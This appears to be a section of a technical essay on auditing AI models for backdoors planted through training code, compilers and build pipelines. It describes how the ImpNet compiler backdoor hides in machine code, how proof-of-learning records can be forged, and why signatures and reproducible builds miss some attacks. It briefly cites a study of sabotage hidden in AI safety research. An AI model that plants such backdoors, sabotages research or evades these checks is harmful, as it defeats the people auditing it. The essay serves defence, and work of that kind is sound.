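AI reviewers can consider what code is for, but they are not yet reliable. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors with AI assistance fully identified 17 per cent of the flaws planted in machine-learning research, while the best AI model identified 32 per cent.

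### Why two honest training runs differ

Retraining the model with trusted software and comparing the weights is not a reliable substitute for reading the code. If the original software had altered the loss, the weights would differ, but they usually differ even when nothing has been tampered with.

One reason results can differ between runs is that rounding depends on the order of additions. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), some methods add the partial results in whatever order the units finish, which can change from one run to the next.

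The same code can also give different results on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that software may round once when calculating *a* × *b* + *c* on one processor and twice on another. Apple's graphics processors turn extremely small numbers into zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them. The same seed can produce different random numbers on different chips. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), Nvidia's circuits for multiplying matrices round at points in the calculation that an ordinary processor can't easily reproduce.

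Training magnifies these differences because each update starts from the weights the last one produced. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. An auditor with two different models therefore can't tell whether tampering or rounding caused the difference.

Developers can get identical results from repeated training runs by fixing the order of every calculation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) cites a team that exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model. PyTorch's deterministic settings can make training repeatable on a single platform and software version, but generally not across different kinds of processor.

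Developers can sometimes make training repeatable on their own hardware with little loss of speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes software that makes training exactly repeatable with "minimal performance overhead". *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a different software rewrite that fixed the order of additions and made matrix multiplication about 20 per cent slower.

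An outside auditor may not have the hardware a model was trained on. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn therefore trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, so that anyone can repeat any update bit for bit on several kinds of processor. They fixed the order in which numbers are added, training text is read and machines exchange data.

This made training much slower:

| Software, on the same six machines | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
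|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch | 1,136,000 | none |
| Repeatable version | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| Repeatable version, with a fingerprint of the model after each update | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as ordinary training. The released run also used fingerprints, which brought it closer to seven times as long, but they expect to remove most of that added delay.

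They also trained with 8-bit numbers to save time. The final loss was about 0.2 higher than in a 16-bit comparison run, which means perplexity was about 22 per cent higher.

Even if training is exactly repeatable, rerunning it in full takes at least as much computation as the original run. Training OPEN-1B used 48 graphics processors for 29.5 days, or about 34,000 processor-hours.

### Checking a sample of the updates

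An auditor can save most of that work by replaying only some of the updates. For each one, they load the recorded weights, feed in the recorded batch and compare the result with the recorded fingerprint. If a fraction *f* of the updates are false and the auditor replays *n* of them at random:

chance of finding a false update = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Training OPEN-1B took 80,957 updates. If 1 per cent of them were false, replaying 300 chosen at random would reveal at least one with a probability of about 95 per cent, with 0.4 per cent of the work of replaying them all. But someone who swapped in different weights between two updates might leave only one false update, and 300 replays would find it 0.4 per cent of the time.

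Gensyn's approach is to have many auditors check different updates until together they have covered the whole run. This splits the cost of a full rerun among the auditors but doesn't reduce the total, and each auditor has to trust the others' results.

Replaying a training run and getting identical weights shows only that the weights came from the published data and code. If the published code contained a malicious loss function, every replay would reproduce the backdoor and pass the check, so somebody still has to read the code.

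Earlier methods tolerated small differences between runs. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the batches and settings used in between. A verifier repeats the training for some intervals, typically those with the largest changes, and accepts the record if the new weights are close enough to the saved ones.

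The permitted distance has to be large enough to allow for rounding differences, which also leaves room for dishonest changes. By 2022, researchers had described ways to forge an acceptable record with less work than real training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), a team that included some of the original inventors found ways to do it with even less work. They concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how training works.

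*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof-of-training-data, in which the developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and a series of saved models. A model does unusually well on examples it has just been trained on. If a saved model shows no such improvement on a batch the developer claims to have used, the developer's record is probably false.

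This test needs only a pass through the data, with no retraining. It finds large omissions better than small additions, because the model still learns the declared examples when a few secret ones are added. Donaghy and colleagues criticize both methods for this, since a backdoor may need only a few examples.

Cryptographic proofs could establish whether the developer followed the declared procedure. The developer's computer produces a short proof that it carried out each calculation correctly. Anyone can check this proof quickly without repeating the training, but producing it is extremely slow.

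*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving each training update took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million weights and batches of 16 pictures. Checking the finished proof took 0.13 seconds. At 15 minutes each, proving OPEN-1B's 80,957 updates would take 2.3 years, even if it had only 10 million weights.

*zkDL* (2023) reported much faster proofs, at less than a second per update, for a simpler network of the same size and batches of 64. But a typical OPEN-1B update processed 4.7 million tokens with 1.6 billion weights, which takes roughly 10 million times as much arithmetic. If proving time grew in proportion, a one-second proof would take about four months, and the developer would need one for every update. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be millions of times faster to make this practical.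 Even then, a proof would show only that the developer ran the declared code, which could itself be malicious.

### Inspecting a compiled filter

None of these checks covers what happens after training. Clifford and colleagues looked for their own compiler backdoor, ImpNet, in the machine code of an infected language model. They used Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency that translates machine code into rough but readable source code.

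The backdoor left the program's overall structure unchanged. One function called three extra functions that tested for the trigger, which added about 600 lines to that function's 12,000, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. The names of the extra functions offered a clue, but an attacker who distributes a compiled file can remove them, and Ghidra had already failed to recover the names of 114 harmless functions. Clifford and colleagues concluded that an inspector could find the backdoor if they knew the exact attack, but generally not otherwise.

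AI agents now make this kind of inspection much cheaper. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find backdoors in the machine code of web servers and other network programs. The best model it reported on, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 49 per cent of tasks. Across the models, agents reported problems in clean programs 28 per cent of the time. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.6 found the malicious function and the instruction that ran the attacker's commands, but judged it to be a normal feature.

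A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, however, found 46 per cent of the backdoors with no false alarms, according to Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page for the same test. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones would probably do better.

Grabowski and colleagues say the planted backdoors were also fairly easy to find. In one successful search, the agent noticed that a web server could run commands, which was suspicious in itself. ImpNet's extra functions only do arithmetic, like most of the program around them, so success on network programs may not carry over to compiled models.

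### Testing the compiler

Clifford and colleagues also considered defences that don't require reading machine code. Metamorphic testing changes a model in ways that shouldn't affect its answers, compiles each version and checks that the answers stay the same. This finds ordinary compiler bugs, but ImpNet changes answers only when the trigger is present.

Another option is to run the compiled model twice on each input, once with slight random noise added. If the noise destroys the trigger, the two answers will differ. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. The method also suits pictures better than comments, since changing words at random can change a comment's meaning.

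The website could instead compile its filter with two unrelated compilers and hold back any comment if the two versions clearly disagree about it. ImpNet replaces the filter's whole answer, so the disagreement would be easy to tell from rounding differences, unless both compilers contained the same backdoor. Every comment would again take twice the computing.

This comparison could miss the attack that Chen and colleagues carried out through uncompromised compilers. One of their backdoors worked with all three compilers they tested, so two compiled versions could give the same wrong label. Running the uncompiled model alongside them would expose the difference, but the website would lose the speed that compiling was meant to provide. Clifford and colleagues discuss a related plan to compile each layer with a different compiler, and caution that using more compilers gives attackers more programs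 to target.

Translation validation uses proof instead of testing. After each compilation, a separate program tries to prove that the compiled model does the same calculation as the original. It would reject a model with the ImpNet backdoor, because the backdoor adds a branch that the original model doesn't have.

Rounding makes the method hard to apply to deep-learning compilers. Even an honestly compiled model produces slightly different scores from the original, so a validator that required exact equality would reject it. A validator that ignored rounding and used exact arithmetic would accept honestly compiled models, but it would also accept Chen and colleagues' attack, which works only because of rounding.

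Even in ordinary software, a compiler's translation can be correct but insecure. Clifford and colleagues cite research by D'Silva and others on this problem. For example, a program may overwrite a password in memory after using it. If nothing reads that memory again, the compiler can correctly remove the overwrite to save time, which leaves the password in place.

### Rebuilding the compiler from its source

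Even if reviewers have read a compiler's source code, the copy offered for download may not match it. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. According to Hatta, projects such as the Linux distribution Debian have invested heavily in reproducible builds so that users can detect a compromised build server. If an attacker alters the file on the server, independent rebuilds won't match it.

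Reproducible builds don't catch an attack like Thompson's, in which the compiler inserts a backdoor that isn't in the source code. Everyone who uses the same infected compiler gets the same infected file, so all the copies match.

Wheeler proposed a solution, diverse double-compiling, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). It requires the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler from an unrelated source:

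1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new version of the suspect compiler. Its machine code will look different because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave as the source code describes.
2. Use this new version to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean, it was built from the same source code by a compiler that behaves the same way, so the two files should be identical. If it contains Thompson's self-copying change, the files will differ. The second compiler should not have inserted that change in the first step, so the new version couldn't pass it on in the second.

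The second compiler may be slow or have unrelated faults, as long as it doesn't contain a matching backdoor. The method also requires reproducible compilation. Wheeler later applied it to GCC, a widely used compiler, and used it to detect a deliberate backdoor of Thompson's kind in a small compiler. A match shows only that a compiler corresponds to its source code, which someone still has to read.

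Diverse double-compiling doesn't transfer directly to compiled models. Two unrelated deep-learning compilers produce different machine code from the same model, and that code also rounds numbers differently. Because a deep-learning compiler compiles models rather than itself, there is no second round of compilation that would make the two results match.

An auditor could still apply the idea to the deep-learning compiler itself. TVM, the one that Clifford and colleagues infected, is largely ordinary software built with an ordinary compiler. The auditor could build TVM's source code with two unrelated compilers, compile the filter with each copy of TVM and compare the results. Both copies would follow the same rules for ordering sums, so the compiled filters should match if the auditor fixes any settings that TVM chooses by timing different versions. A mismatch could expose a backdoor that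 one of the ordinary compilers had added to TVM, but the comparison would not reveal a backdoor in TVM's own source code.

### What a signature certifies

Most users can't rebuild their software, so they rely on signed records. These are cheap to check, but each one covers a narrow claim.

| Record | Who or what signs it | What a valid signature certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Signed file | The developer | Someone with the developer's key approved exactly this file |
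| Build attestation | The build service | The service reports that it made the file from a named version of the source code |
| Signed training record | The model's developer | The developer declares which data and code produced the model |
| Hardware attestation | A protected part of the processor | The machine loaded a particular piece of software |

Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends signing training records and regularly comparing a deployed model's weights with a stored hash. These checks would expose someone who tampered with a file after it was signed, such as an intruder who replaced the website's finished filter with a poisoned one. Banerjee argues that protection against tampering lags behind the protection of secret weights, for which the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework.

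Signatures offer little protection when malicious code enters a build before the signing step, because the build service signs the backdoored program as it would any other. The build attestation may even be accurate, since the service did use the named source code. The Miasma worm spread partly through packages with valid signatures.

An attacker may also hold a legitimate signing key. Kokkonis and colleagues describe the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, in which the attacker had become an official maintainer and signed the backdoored releases. The signatures correctly identified who had approved the files, but users had no reason to distrust that person. The attack came to light because of unexpected changes in performance.

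Clifford and colleagues likewise argue that a signature identifies a model's source, but the user still has to trust that source's entire supply chain. They advise people who run safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify.

### Trusting the checking tools

Each of these checks depends on software that could itself be malicious. An inspector who reads machine code relies on Ghidra or a similar tool to translate it correctly. Researchers have built a C compiler with a mathematical proof that its translations are correct, but they used other software to construct and check the proof. Clifford and colleagues call this a potential bootstrap problem, because there may be no way to verify the checking tools except with those same tools.

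Using independent tools makes an attack harder, but the auditor still has to trust those tools. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of compromising any one compiler. If the two compilers in Wheeler's method are independent, the chance of compromising both is 1 in 10,000, and the two backdoors would also have to match. If the compilers share code or come from the same download server, the chance of compromising both could be close to 1 per cent.

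Auditors can replay OPEN-1B's training on chips from several manufacturers, so a chip that secretly altered the results would probably produce a mismatch. But all the replays use RepOps, Gensyn's own mathematical library, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If someone maliciously changed RepOps before the original run, every machine could produce the same wrong result. To detect the change by comparison, someone would have to write a second library independently and make it round every number in exactly the same way.
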